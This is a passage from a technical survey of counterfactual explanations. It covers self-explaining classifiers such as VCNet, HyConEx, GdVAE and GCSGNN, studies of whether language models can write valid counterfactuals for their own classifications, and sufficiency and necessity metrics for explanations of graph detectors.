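A valid counterfactual may not resemble any real member of its new class. In *VCNet*, Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to CounterNet and replaced its generator with a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. In the conditional version, both steps also use the input's class, so the code can leave the class out and record everything else. For handwritten digits, the code might describe the handwriting while the class determines which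 digit to draw.

VCNet's predictor learns to classify inputs while its autoencoder learns to reconstruct them, using the predictor's class probabilities in place of a label. This training uses no counterfactuals. To explain a decision, VCNet keeps the autoencoder's encoding of the input but swaps two of the class probabilities before decoding. For example, if the predictor gives class A 60%, class B 30% and class C 10%, the decoder receives 30%, 60% and 10%, and reconstructs the input as though it belonged to B.

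This procedure does not guarantee that the predictor will classify the result as B. To find out how much joint training helps, Guyomard and colleagues also built a post hoc version, training the predictor first and the autoencoder afterwards. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals.

| Dataset | CounterNet | VCNet | Post hoc VCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
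| OULAD (course dropout) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Student (exam results) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Titanic (survival) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Validity fell on every dataset, while accuracy changed little. This is better evidence for joint training than CounterNet's comparison with unrelated methods, because the two versions of VCNet have nearly the same parts. The one other difference is that the predictor and autoencoder share their first layers in VCNet but not in the post hoc version, so some of the benefit may come from sharing layers. The result also applies only to generators that make a single attempt. A post hoc method can check its output against the classifier and try again, as C-CHVAE does.

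VCNet's counterfactuals were more realistic than CounterNet's. Guyomard and colleagues measured how far each one was from the nearest real example with the same verdict, relative to the typical distance between such examples. On the Adult dataset, this ratio was 0.04 for VCNet and 0.31 for CounterNet. But VCNet changed the input more on five of the six datasets. On the breast cancer data, the average size of the change, called proximity, was 5.27 for VCNet and 1.51 for CounterNet.

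Guyomard and colleagues call VCNet "self-explainable" because its generator constrains the predictor during training. The prediction doesn't depend on the counterfactual, which VCNet can generate later or not at all. In SCFED, by contrast, the factual subgraph contributes to the final score.

### HyConEx and its claim to be first

Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues (2025), in *HyConEx*, took counterfactuals from the classifier's own weights. HyConEx is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. For each input x, it produces a separate linear classifier with one row of weights per class. The classifier multiplies the features by a row's weights and adds the results and a constant to get the score for that class. The highest score determines the verdict. The same rows also provide the counterfactuals. To get one for class m, HyConEx subtracts row m from the input:

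x′ = x − W_m

Suppose x is (3, 1) and the row for class m is (1, −2). The counterfactual x′ is then (2, 3). Under the original weights, ignoring the constant, the score for m falls from 1 to −4. The counterfactual can still be valid because HyConEx produces new weights for x′, and training rewards it when those weights assign x′ to m. An analyst therefore can't read the rows as ordinary importance scores and expect them to explain why the counterfactual works.

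Training also penalizes counterfactuals that are far from x or that fall where members of the target class are rare. Marszalek and colleagues tested these penalties on the HELOC dataset. They counted a counterfactual as plausible if its estimated density exceeded the median for the training data. When they rewarded only a change of verdict, every counterfactual was valid, but the average change to the input was 6.39 and none were plausible. Adding the distance penalty reduced the average change to 0.098 and made 39% plausible. With both penalties, the average change was 0.416 and 60% were plausible.

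CEGP, a search method, reversed the same classifier's verdicts with an average change of 0.027, so HyConEx's changes were about 15 times larger than necessary. However, HyConEx's changes were more plausible and took 0.019 seconds to compute, compared with nearly 12 hours for CEGP.

Marszalek and colleagues report that HyConEx had a lower AUROC than IMN, a similar hypernetwork without counterfactuals, on 13 of 18 datasets, by as much as 0.05, and a higher one on four. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks members of a class above non-members, with 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. They conclude that adding counterfactuals doesn't compromise classification, but their results are less favourable than that.

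CounterNet combined predictions and counterfactuals in a deep learning model in 2021, and VCNet did so in 2022. The HyConEx paper cites neither and incorrectly describes HyConEx as the first deep learning model to do this. Guo and colleagues had already called CounterNet "the first (and only) method" of this kind. Unlike both earlier models, HyConEx uses the classifier's weights as counterfactuals and returns one for every alternative class at once.

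### An exact solution in latent space

The networks described so far learn to approximate a nearby counterfactual. In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024), Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues instead designed an image classifier simple enough for a formula to give the nearest counterfactual. GdVAE also compresses each image into a code, z, which is a point in latent space. It models the codes of each class as a cloud of points around an average, the class prototype. GdVAE is a generative classifier, meaning that it classifies an image by comparing how likely the image's code would be under each class.

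If the clouds have the same spread, the comparison between two classes reduces to a linear score:

f(z) = w · z + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The direction w depends on the difference between the two prototypes, adjusted for the spread. The score is also the logarithm of the odds, so a user can request a counterfactual with a particular probability. The nearest code with a target score δ is

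z′ = z + κw, where κ = (δ − w · z − b) / (w · w)

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (1, 1). The original score is 3 + 4 = 7, which corresponds to a probability of over 99.9% for the first class. Suppose the user requests a score of −1, or a probability of about 27%. Since w · w is 25, κ is (−1 − 7) / 25 = −0.32. The new code is

z′ = (1 − 0.96, 1 − 1.28) = (0.04, −0.28)

Its score is 0.12 − 1.12 = −1, as requested. The code has moved 1.6 units, the shortest move that reaches that score.

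This guarantee applies only to the code. GdVAE has to decode z′ into an image for the user, and encoding that image may not give back z′. Haselhoff and colleagues added a training loss that penalizes this mismatch. They requested counterfactuals at probabilities from 5% to 95% and fed the images back into the classifier. The typical error was about 0.09 on the probability scale for handwritten zeros and ones. For smiling faces, it was about 0.19, so a request for 70% could easily produce an image that scores 50% or 90%. The shortest move in latent space also may not produce the smallest visible change.

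GdVAE's simple classifier reduced its accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, GdVAE reached 65.1%, while a similar model with an unrestricted classifier reached 69.0%. The two models were equally accurate at classifying faces by gender.

Haselhoff and colleagues also generated "global" counterfactuals by moving each code straight towards the other class's prototype. These changed the image more but revealed something about the classifier as a whole. The prototype for smiling looked female, and the classifier was slightly less accurate for men (89.9%) than for women (91.1%). The nearest counterfactuals had not revealed this, because they change each face as little as possible.

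### Reusable edits to a graph

In *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, He and Li (2026) looked for changes that alter the verdict on many graphs. Their system, GCSGNN, encodes a whole graph as one list of numbers, its embedding. An edit replaces the numbers at a few positions in the list. For example, an edit that puts −1 in the second position and 0.1 in the fourth changes the embedding (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.8) to (0.2, −1, −0.3, 0.1). GCSGNN learns a small set of these edits while it learns to classify, and applies the same set to every graph.

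A decoder then turns the edited embedding back into a graph, which may contain different nodes and edges. During training, GCSGNN classifies the edited embedding directly. For the final test, Zheng and colleagues re-encode the decoded graph and classify the result. This test is stricter because an edit can change the embedding's classification but lose that effect in decoding.

They measure coverage, the share of graphs in an undesired class for which at least one edit produces a graph in the desired class. In the HyConEx experiments, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs for which a method returns any counterfactual, valid or not. Their proximity measure for graphs adds up squared differences in nodes, edges and their features, so its values aren't comparable with those for tabular data. The results below are for two collections of molecules, AIDS and MUTAG.

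| Method | AIDS coverage | AIDS proximity | MUTAG coverage | MUTAG proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSGNN | 80.28% | 16.31 | 99.84% | 14.15 |
| GNNExplainer | 0% | none | 87.58% | 17.98 |
| GCFExplainer | 2.82% | 8.10 | 34.52% | 8.79 |
| RCExplainer | 0.04% | 4.69 | 26.61% | 8.65 |
| InduCE | 0% | none | 0.65% | 5.62 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0% | none | 0.48% | 10.25 |

GCSGNN had by far the highest coverage on AIDS, though it varied considerably between training runs. Its edits were also large. On AIDS, its average proximity was twice that of GCFExplainer, and on MUTAG only GNNExplainer changed the graphs more. A method with low coverage may succeed only on the easiest graphs, so its low proximity doesn't show that it would make smaller changes than GCSGNN to the rest. But high coverage is easier to achieve with large changes. A system could reach full coverage by replacing every graph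 with the same typical member of the desired class, and this would explain nothing about the original graphs. Some of the distance may also come from imperfect decoding, which would alter a graph even without an edit.

The other five methods in the table are post hoc, and Zheng and colleagues applied them to a trained GCSGNN. This keeps the classifier constant, but that classifier had learned to respond to GCSGNN's own edits. The methods also differ in what they can change. Bajaj and colleagues' RCExplainer chooses edges to remove, whereas GCSGNN can also add edges and replace atoms, so it can reverse verdicts that depend on something missing from the graph.

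Zheng and colleagues tested joint training more directly by training GCSGNN's classifier first and its counterfactual components afterwards. This post hoc version lost the most coverage of the four variants they tried. For each of the other three, they froze one component taken from the post hoc version and trained the rest together. Freezing the encoder or the decoder also reduced coverage substantially, while freezing the final classification layers made less difference. Along with the VCNet comparison, these results suggest that joint training helps mainly by producing an encoding that the generator can edit and decode reliably. They provide little evidence about whether the edits reveal the classifier's real reasons.

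GCSGNN's altered graphs looked meaningful in one example. Zheng and colleagues converted images of handwritten digits into graphs and looked for edits that would turn a 0 into a 1. One edit added a vertical stroke to wide zeros, and another removed the loop from narrow ones. GNNExplainer changed the verdict slightly more often, but its example in the paper consists of scattered pixels that resemble neither digit, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than to a useful explanation.

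### What an analyst learns from altering and deleting

The value of an altered input depends on whether an analyst can use the difference between it and the original. *CANDICE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects attacks in network traffic and explains each alert. Its detector compresses the traffic features into eight numbers and then classifies them. Training encourages these numbers to vary independently. The explainer searches for a similar traffic record that the same detector would classify as harmless. It changes as few features as it can, keeps fixed properties such as the protocol unchanged, and keeps the other features within realistic ranges.

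CANDICE is a borderline case of self-explanation. A user receives the verdict and explanation from one system, but the explainer starts searching only after the detector is complete. The explainer needs only the detector's outputs, and Li and colleagues also used it on other detectors. They classify it as post hoc, although they shaped the detector's encoding to make explanation easier.

In one example, the detector flagged a connection that used encrypted web-address lookups as a hidden channel. The connection lasted longer, sent more data and had more varied packet lengths than its harmless counterpart. In another example, a flood of connection requests, the flagged connection was shorter than its counterpart. An analyst learns the direction and size of each difference and could use them to set a filtering rule.

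Deleting the duration would show only that it mattered, and even that result would depend on the value that replaced it. To check their explanations, Li and colleagues set the top-ranked features to zero and measured how far the detector's score for the original verdict fell. With one version of the detector, setting two features to zero lowered the score to 56%. But for a flood of very short connections, a duration of zero would make the traffic look more like an attack. Li and colleagues standardized the data for training. If they also did so before setting features to zero, a zero would represent an average duration instead, and the test could have the opposite result for the same feature.

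CANDICE generates five counterfactuals for each alert and ranks features by how often they change. When Li and colleagues repeated the process, on average at most about seven of the top ten features stayed the same. An analyst who sees only one run could therefore mistake one of several possible changes for the decisive one.

For a smart contract, deletion has a practical advantage: everything in the factual subgraph comes from the contract, so an analyst can find each instruction in the bytecode and investigate what it does. An altered contract could answer questions that deletion cannot, such as whether the detector would have passed the program with a check on who may call it. But someone would first have to generate a believable contract. GCSGNN's decoder has to determine whether an edge connects each pair of nodes, and a graph with 2,000 instructions has about four million ordered pairs.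 Even a perfect decoder would return a graph without the values of constants, which *SEASONED* discards, so the analyst could not run the altered program to see whether it was harmless.

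## Language models that write counterfactuals for their own classifications

CounterNet, VCNet and GdVAE each need a generator trained on the kind of data they explain. A large language model can already write believable text, so a user without access to its weights can ask it to rewrite an input as a counterfactual. Someone then has to check whether the rewrite changes the model's classification.

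### Checking the rewrite in a new session

In the usual test, the model classifies a text, rewrites it so that its own verdict would change, and then classifies the rewrite without access to the earlier conversation. The rewrite is a valid counterfactual if the model now gives the verdict the user asked for.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) illustrates the test with a one-line review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The model labels it negative. Asked for a minimal edit that would make the label positive, it calls the movie "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". In a new session it labels this version positive, so the counterfactual is valid. But the edit replaces all three criticisms, so a reader can't tell whether the original label depended on one of them or on all three.

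The new session matters because a language model bases each answer on all the text in its context. If the request for a positive version is still there, the model may label the rewrite positive because of the request. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy required a separate session for this reason in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024).

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the results change when a model checks its rewrites with the earlier conversation still present. In one task, the model had to change a maths problem so that the answer became a given number. When Gemma 2 27B solved its rewritten problems, it reached the requested number for 6% of them in a new session and for 85% with the earlier conversation present. The earlier conversation can also lower the success rate. On sentences from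 film reviews, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the intended label to 92% of its rewrites in a new session but only 54% in the old one.

One of the maths problems describes a box that holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first amount from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new session, it answered 26 to the changed problem. The rewrite was wrong both as mathematics and as a prediction of the model's own answer. Raising the second amount of jelly beans to 6.5 pounds would have given 25.

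### How often the verdict changes

Madsen and colleagues ran an early version of the test on the 2023 chat models Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions about two collections of short stories, and decided whether one passage implies another. Llama 2 and Mistral wrote consistently valid counterfactuals only for the film reviews. Falcon did not do well on any task.

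They also tried explanations based on deletion. The model listed the words needed to determine the answer, the researchers blacked them out, and the explanation passed if the model then answered "unknown". Llama 2 70B's deletion explanations worked for the implication task and one of the story tasks, but not for the film reviews, where its counterfactuals had worked.

Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that the model had misclassified, with good reason. If a model mislabels a positive review as negative and is then asked for a negative version, it could return the review unchanged and still pass. But analysts often want an explanation because a classification looks wrong, and these results don't cover misclassified texts.

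Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models released between mid-2024 and early 2025 on six datasets. The datasets contained maths problems, film-review sentences, financial tweets, pairs of sentences that may imply or contradict each other, descriptions of people whose income the model had to guess, and hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan. They drew 250 maths problems and 250 examples from each class in the other datasets. The basic prompt asked for a revised text that would get a particular answer.

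The table gives their results for two tasks at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Edit size is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the rewrite, as a percentage of the length of the longer text. It covers only valid rewrites.

| Model | Reviews: valid | Reviews: edit size | Income: valid | Income: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
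| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 80% | 6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42% | 67% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 76% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 48% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 59% | 0% | none |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 72% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 49% | 34% | 12% |

Gemma 2 9B almost never produced a usable rewrite for the income task. No model succeeded on more than 13% of the maths problems, where only one number is accepted. The review task is much less strict, because many different sentences count as a positive review.

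Validity alone is a poor measure of an explanation because it doesn't measure how much of the text changed. On the reviews, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small had nearly the same validity, but Gemma's edits amounted to 72% of the text and Mistral's to 48%. Gemma had more or less written new reviews. Edit sizes are not comparable between the two tasks, because the income descriptions are longer and changing a single fact affects a smaller share of the text.

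Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. The larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons, with one tie, although they write that the smaller models tended to do so more often.

Kalyvas and colleagues found a much clearer effect of size. Their September 2026 paper tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion, all from 2024. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence implies another, using the test sets of ERASER, a benchmark in which people have marked the evidence for each label. When asked directly for a minimal edit to a review, the smallest Llama model produced a valid counterfactual 3% of the time and the largest 82%. For Qwen, validity rose from 17% to 94%. Across all their settings, each doubling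 in model size was associated with an increase in validity of about 12 percentage points.

Madsen and Kalyvas both use "faithfulness" for the share of rewrites that change the verdict, which other researchers call validity. A rewrite can change the verdict without reflecting what the model based its original verdict on.

### The trade-off between validity and minimality

None of these tests can determine whether a rewrite was minimal, because that would require searching all possible texts for the smallest edit that changes the verdict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using tasks with so few possible inputs that they could try every one.

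In one task, a model used a house's area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. Only 1,600 combinations were possible, and the researchers had the model classify every one. This gave them the model's entire decision boundary, so they could look up the nearest house that the model classified differently. The other two tasks were to use a person's age and education to predict whether they earned over $50,000 (1,920 combinations), and to use a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether they had heart disease (1,936 combinations).

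To measure distance, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. Suppose a model judges a house of 3,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor to be below the price limit, and the nearest house above the limit differs only in having 4,500 square feet. The area changes by 1,500 square feet out of a range of 9,500, or 0.16, so the average over the four features is 0.04. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.73. The excess distance, beyond the 0.04 that was needed, is 0.69.

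The seven models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the reasoning model o3. Each wrote a counterfactual for every possible input under two prompts. One simply asked for a revision that would change the verdict. The other asked for the smallest such revision, explained the distance formula, and told the model to aim just across its "internal decision boundary". These are the averages over the seven models:

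| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models were not asked for the smallest change, nearly all their counterfactuals were valid, but on two tasks they overshot the change needed by more than a third of the full range. When they were asked for the smallest change, most of their counterfactuals were invalid. They found an exact nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time on average with this prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

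Validity is better evidence than excess distance of how well the models located their boundaries. Excess distance covers only valid counterfactuals, and a small edit succeeds mainly when the original input was already close to the boundary, so the distances in the last column can be small even if the models located the boundary poorly. If a model's edits landed near its boundary, with small errors in both directions, about half of them would cross it. Four of the seven models achieved this rate on the income task, the simplest of the three. In every other case, validity was between 10% and 40%, so the models usually changed the input too little. Mayne and colleagues did not report how far the failed edits fell short, which would show whether the models could at least roughly locate the boundary.

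They did check several other explanations for the failures. Twenty rewordings of the request made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's results. Nor did three other ways of measuring distance remove the trade-off. (The paper describes the distance check as using house prices, but the figures it gives for the original distance match the income task.)

Perhaps the models had no stable boundary to find. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and argues that a single run is not enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful. To see how much this mattered, Mayne and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 50 versions of the income question with the randomness turned up. Its answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50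 versions.

Difficulty with the distance formula does not fully explain the failures either. When the researchers asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the others 58% to 72% of the time. But the reasoning models were not consistently better at writing minimal counterfactuals.

### Asking for the reasons first

A plausible remedy is to have the model identify the important parts of the text before editing them. In Kalyvas's example, the model lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage" as the words behind its classification of the film review. It is then instructed to change as few of these words as possible and nothing else. Its new version is "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which keeps more of the original sentence than the direct rewrite did.

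The results for some of the larger models show that this had no consistent effect on validity.

| Model | Reviews: direct | Reviews: reasons first | Implication: direct | Implication: reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

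Over all ten models and both tasks, asking for reasons before the rewrite raised validity in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in nine. Average validity was 63%, compared with 62% for the direct request. For Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, however, asking for reasons lowered validity on both tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons makes the explanations less faithful. On average, validity was lower than with a third prompt (65%), which kept the model's original classification in the conversation while the model rewrote the text, but it was not lower than with the direct request.

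Asking for reasons made the edits smaller and more like what a person would have changed. Of the three prompts, the one that asked for reasons produced the smallest edits in 15 of 20 cases and, also in 15 of 20, the largest share of edits to words that people had marked as evidence. With Qwen 72B, the average edit to a review shrank from 22% of the text to 11% while validity fell from 94% to 83%, which looks like the trade-off in the house-price task. But with Llama 70B, edits shrank from 12% to 8% and validity rose, so smaller edits can be more effective if they are better chosen.

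Dehghanighobadi and colleagues earlier got less encouraging results when they also had models identify the reasons first and then alter only those parts. Validity fell in 30 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, including all seven models on the hypothetical decisions. One possible reason is that the listed words did not determine the verdict, so restricting the edits to them ruled out the changes that would have worked.

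### Knowing the boundary or knowing the classes

A valid counterfactual is evidence that the model knows where its decision boundary lies only if a writer who did not know the boundary would probably fail to cross it. The film review clearly does not meet this condition, because anyone who can write a favourable review can produce a text that this model, and almost any other competent classifier, would label positive. The model may have written a typical example of the other class, using only its general knowledge of reviews.

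Madsen and colleagues recognised this possibility in 2024. The same weights produce the classification and the rewrite, so in principle the model could draw on information about its own behaviour. But if it imitates people well enough at both tasks, its counterfactuals will pass the test even without using that information.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If a model can locate its decision boundary, its counterfactuals should depend on the starting point and stop soon after crossing the boundary. If it writes typical examples of the target class, it should produce the same few examples wherever it starts. The results of Mayne and colleagues fit the second prediction much better. When o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B often turned people with low incomes into people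 between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. These answers are valid, but they would also be valid for almost any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses and higher incomes for mid-career graduates.

DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could also use that reasoning to compare the accounts. In 30 randomly chosen cases from the house-price task, the model did not explicitly try to predict its own verdict on a candidate house. It often wrote about the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model that it couldn't consult. When the researchers told it to propose at least five candidates and predict its own verdict on each, validity rose only from 21% to 23%. Written reasoning may not reflect all that happens inside a model, but this result at least shows that the failure wasn't simply due to a missing instruction.

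The wording of the request also made little difference in the early tests. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B how "you" would classify a text and how "a human" would, and its counterfactuals were about equally likely to be valid with either wording. Kalyvas's direct prompt asks for an edit that would change the prediction of "the classifier", without mentioning that the model is explaining itself. A high score is therefore unlikely to depend on the model recognising that classifier as itself.

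Kalyvas and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. The larger models changed their own verdicts more often, and more of their edits fell on the words that people had marked as evidence. But larger models may simply be better at judging and editing reviews as a person would, which would improve both measures without any self-knowledge. Giving Qwen's rewrites to Llama and Llama's to Qwen would help to separate the two explanations. If the rewrites changed the other model's verdict just as often, there would be no sign that either model had special knowledge of itself. The paper doesn't report such a test.

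*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does make this kind of comparison for ordinary prose explanations. It tested 18 models released in 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then tried to predict its judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven real datasets, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

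The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy each explanation provided. If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the explanation provided 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The models scored from 11% to 37%. Explanations by a different model that had made the same judgement helped less, even when that model was stronger. General knowledge about heart disease should have been equally useful whichever model supplied it, so this is evidence that the explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them.

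That information was still unreliable. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

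These results are compatible with the failures on house prices. A model may be able to report that area affects its judgement more than the number of floors does, yet be unable to identify the area at which its verdict changes. The relative importance of features helps someone predict the model's behaviour on related cases, but a minimal counterfactual requires the point at which the verdict changes. The models are also from different generations. None of the four studies of self-written counterfactuals included a model released after April 2025, so it is unclear how well later models would do.

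### Training and detection

Mayne and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures partly to training. Language models learn to predict text and to give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, but the usual methods never reward a model for correctly predicting its own behavior in a separate session. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suggest making counterfactuals part of training. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which additional training improved a model's predictions about its own abilities, and suggest that such training might improve explanations too.

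None of these studies trained a model this way to write counterfactuals, and the reward would need careful design. A model rewarded only for changing its verdict could learn to write a typical example of the other class every time. Penalizing distance from the original input would discourage this. But the model classifies with the same weights, so training could also move the decision boundary to suit the counterfactuals, as can happen in CounterNet. Self-explanations are also hard to evaluate, so Madsen and colleagues propose training a model on one kind of explanation and testing whether it gets better at others, which would be evidence of a broader ability to explain itself.

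The four studies also don't include a detection task, such as identifying toxic language, fraud or malicious code. In such a task, it would matter a great deal whether the model knows where the boundary between the classes lies or only what each class looks like. If a language model were asked to change a malicious contract so that it would pass, it could return an ordinary harmless contract. The new verdict would be correct, but an analyst would learn nothing about which routine made the model flag the original.

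An analyst can learn more from such a rewrite by undoing its changes one at a time and classifying each version in a new session. If restoring a single call triggers the alarm again, the verdict on the rewrite depends on the absence of that call. Guo and colleagues similarly undid CounterNet's smallest changes and kept the ones that mattered. The evidence then comes from the classifier's responses to each version, and the language model only has to supply a plausible starting point.

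## How the explanations are measured

Researchers usually score an explanation of a graph detector's classification by running the detector again on parts of the graph. The detector should return the original classification when run on the factual subgraph S alone, and a different one when run on the remainder R. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) turned these two tests into scores, the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity (PN), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. *SEASONED* reports both scores and the average size of S.

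### Sufficiency, necessity and size

For a collection of N graphs, let ŷ(G) be the detector's verdict on a whole graph G. Then

PS = (number of graphs for which ŷ(S) = ŷ(G)) / N

PN = (number of graphs for which ŷ(R) ≠ ŷ(G)) / N

Both formulas use the detector's own classification, not the true label, so an explanation of a wrong classification can score as high as an explanation of a correct one.

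Suppose a detector flags five contracts, and an analyst runs it again on S and R for each:

| Contract | Verdict on S | Verdict on R | Edges in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flagged | not flagged | 40 |
| 2 | flagged | flagged | 50 |
| 3 | flagged | flagged | 60 |
| 4 | not flagged | not flagged | 30 |
| 5 | flagged | not flagged | 320 |

The detector flags S in four of the five cases, so PS is 0.8. It no longer flags R in three cases, so PN is 0.6. The average size of S is 100 edges.

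Contracts 2 and 3 might each contain two routines, either of which can carry out the attack alone, with only one in S. In contract 4, S might be a step the attack needs but that looks harmless out of context. Contract 5 passes both tests, but if the whole graph has only 330 edges, the explanation adds little to the flag. As with SCFED's counterfactual loss, an explainer could pass both tests every time by always selecting the whole graph, provided the detector doesn't flag an empty one. PS and PN therefore mean little without the size of S. The average size can also mislead, since it is 100 edges here even though four of the five explanations have 60 or fewer.

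Tan and colleagues combine PS and PN into one score:

F_NS = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

For the five contracts, F_NS is about 0.69. Because F_NS is a harmonic mean, a very low PN makes it low even when PS is high. But it doesn't account for explanation size or show how many explanations pass both tests. Only the explanations for contracts 1 and 5 pass both.

### Testing the scores against known answers

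Tan and colleagues also built a post hoc explainer, CF², that aims for high PS and high PN together. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights separately for each graph, and keeps the edges that end up above 0.5. For explanations made of edges, it minimizes

size + λ · (α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_c)

L_f is zero when the original verdict leads every other verdict on S by at least 0.5. L_c is zero when some other verdict leads the original one on R by at least 0.5. For a detector with two verdicts, both losses are zero when S scores at least 0.75 for the original verdict and R scores at most 0.25. If S scores 0.6, the original verdict leads by 0.2 and L_f is 0.3. CF² therefore checks each requirement separately, whereas SCFED's counterfactual loss for a malicious contract depends only on the difference between the two scores.

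A molecule that causes mutations shows why both requirements matter. The relevant part is nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. An explainer optimized only for sufficiency found the nitrobenzene but also included edges from other carbon rings. An explainer optimized only for necessity selected three edges, enough to break up the nitrobenzene but too few to identify it.

To check whether PS and PN can be trusted, Tan and colleagues used three datasets for which the right explanation was known. Two consisted of artificial graphs with small shapes attached (houses in one, rings in the other), and the attached shape was the right explanation. The third consisted of molecules. The researchers kept 448 mutagenic ones that contained nitrobenzene and 1,853 non-mutagenic ones that didn't, and discarded the 2,036 that broke this pattern. They then ranked explainers by F_NS and by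 F1, which combines precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the right explanation) and recall (the share of the right explanation that the explainer selected). The two rankings were identical on all three datasets.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each ranking contained only four explainers. Four items have just 24 possible orders. A ranking also conceals how far apart the scores are, as the results for the molecules show:

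| Explainer | PS | PN | F_NS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 100% | 97% | 99% | 65% | 89% | 73% |
| GNNExplainer | 97% | 72% | 83% | 60% | 85% | 69% |
| Gem | 76% | 83% | 80% | 63% | 47% | 55% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7% | 96% | 14% | 66% | 39% | 47% |

Gem and CF-GNNExplainer were 66 points apart on F_NS but only 7 points apart on F1. CF² had nearly perfect PS and PN, yet about a third of the edges it selected were outside the nitrobenzene. On the graphs with rings, all four explainers had a PN of 100%, but their recall ranged from 47% to 74%. Explanations can therefore score high on both PS and PN and still contain much irrelevant material or miss much relevant material.

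Known answers reflect how people understand the data, which may not be how the model makes its decisions, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity*. The networks that Tan and colleagues explained were about 98% accurate, so they had learned something that correlated closely with the planted shapes. They could still have relied on only part of each shape, in which case an explanation that correctly identified this part would score lower on recall.

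### Requiring both properties of one explanation

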